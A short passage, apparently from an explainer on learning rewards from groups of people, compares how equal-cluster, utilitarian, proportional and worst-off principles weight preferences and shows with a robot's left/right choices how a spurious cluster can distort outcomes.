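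A fourth option is to give every cluster equal weight, but the result then depends on how the learner divides people. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one viewpoint into two clusters can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. The five minority members would have half of the total weight if they formed one cluster and the majority formed another, but five-sixths if the learner put each of them in a separate cluster.

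The principles also differ in how much harm a false group can do. Suppose all 100 people have the majority's reward, but one of them goes right eight times out of 12 by chance and is put in a separate cluster. The learner then estimates that this person prefers right by 0.69. A utilitarian robot would still always go left, and a proportional one would go left 99% of the time. Under the worst-off principle, the robot would go left only two-thirds of the time, and all 100 people would lose 0.46 per choice, including the person the principle was meant to protect. A team that adopts this principle should therefore test a suspected group on new choices before letting it change the robot's behaviour.
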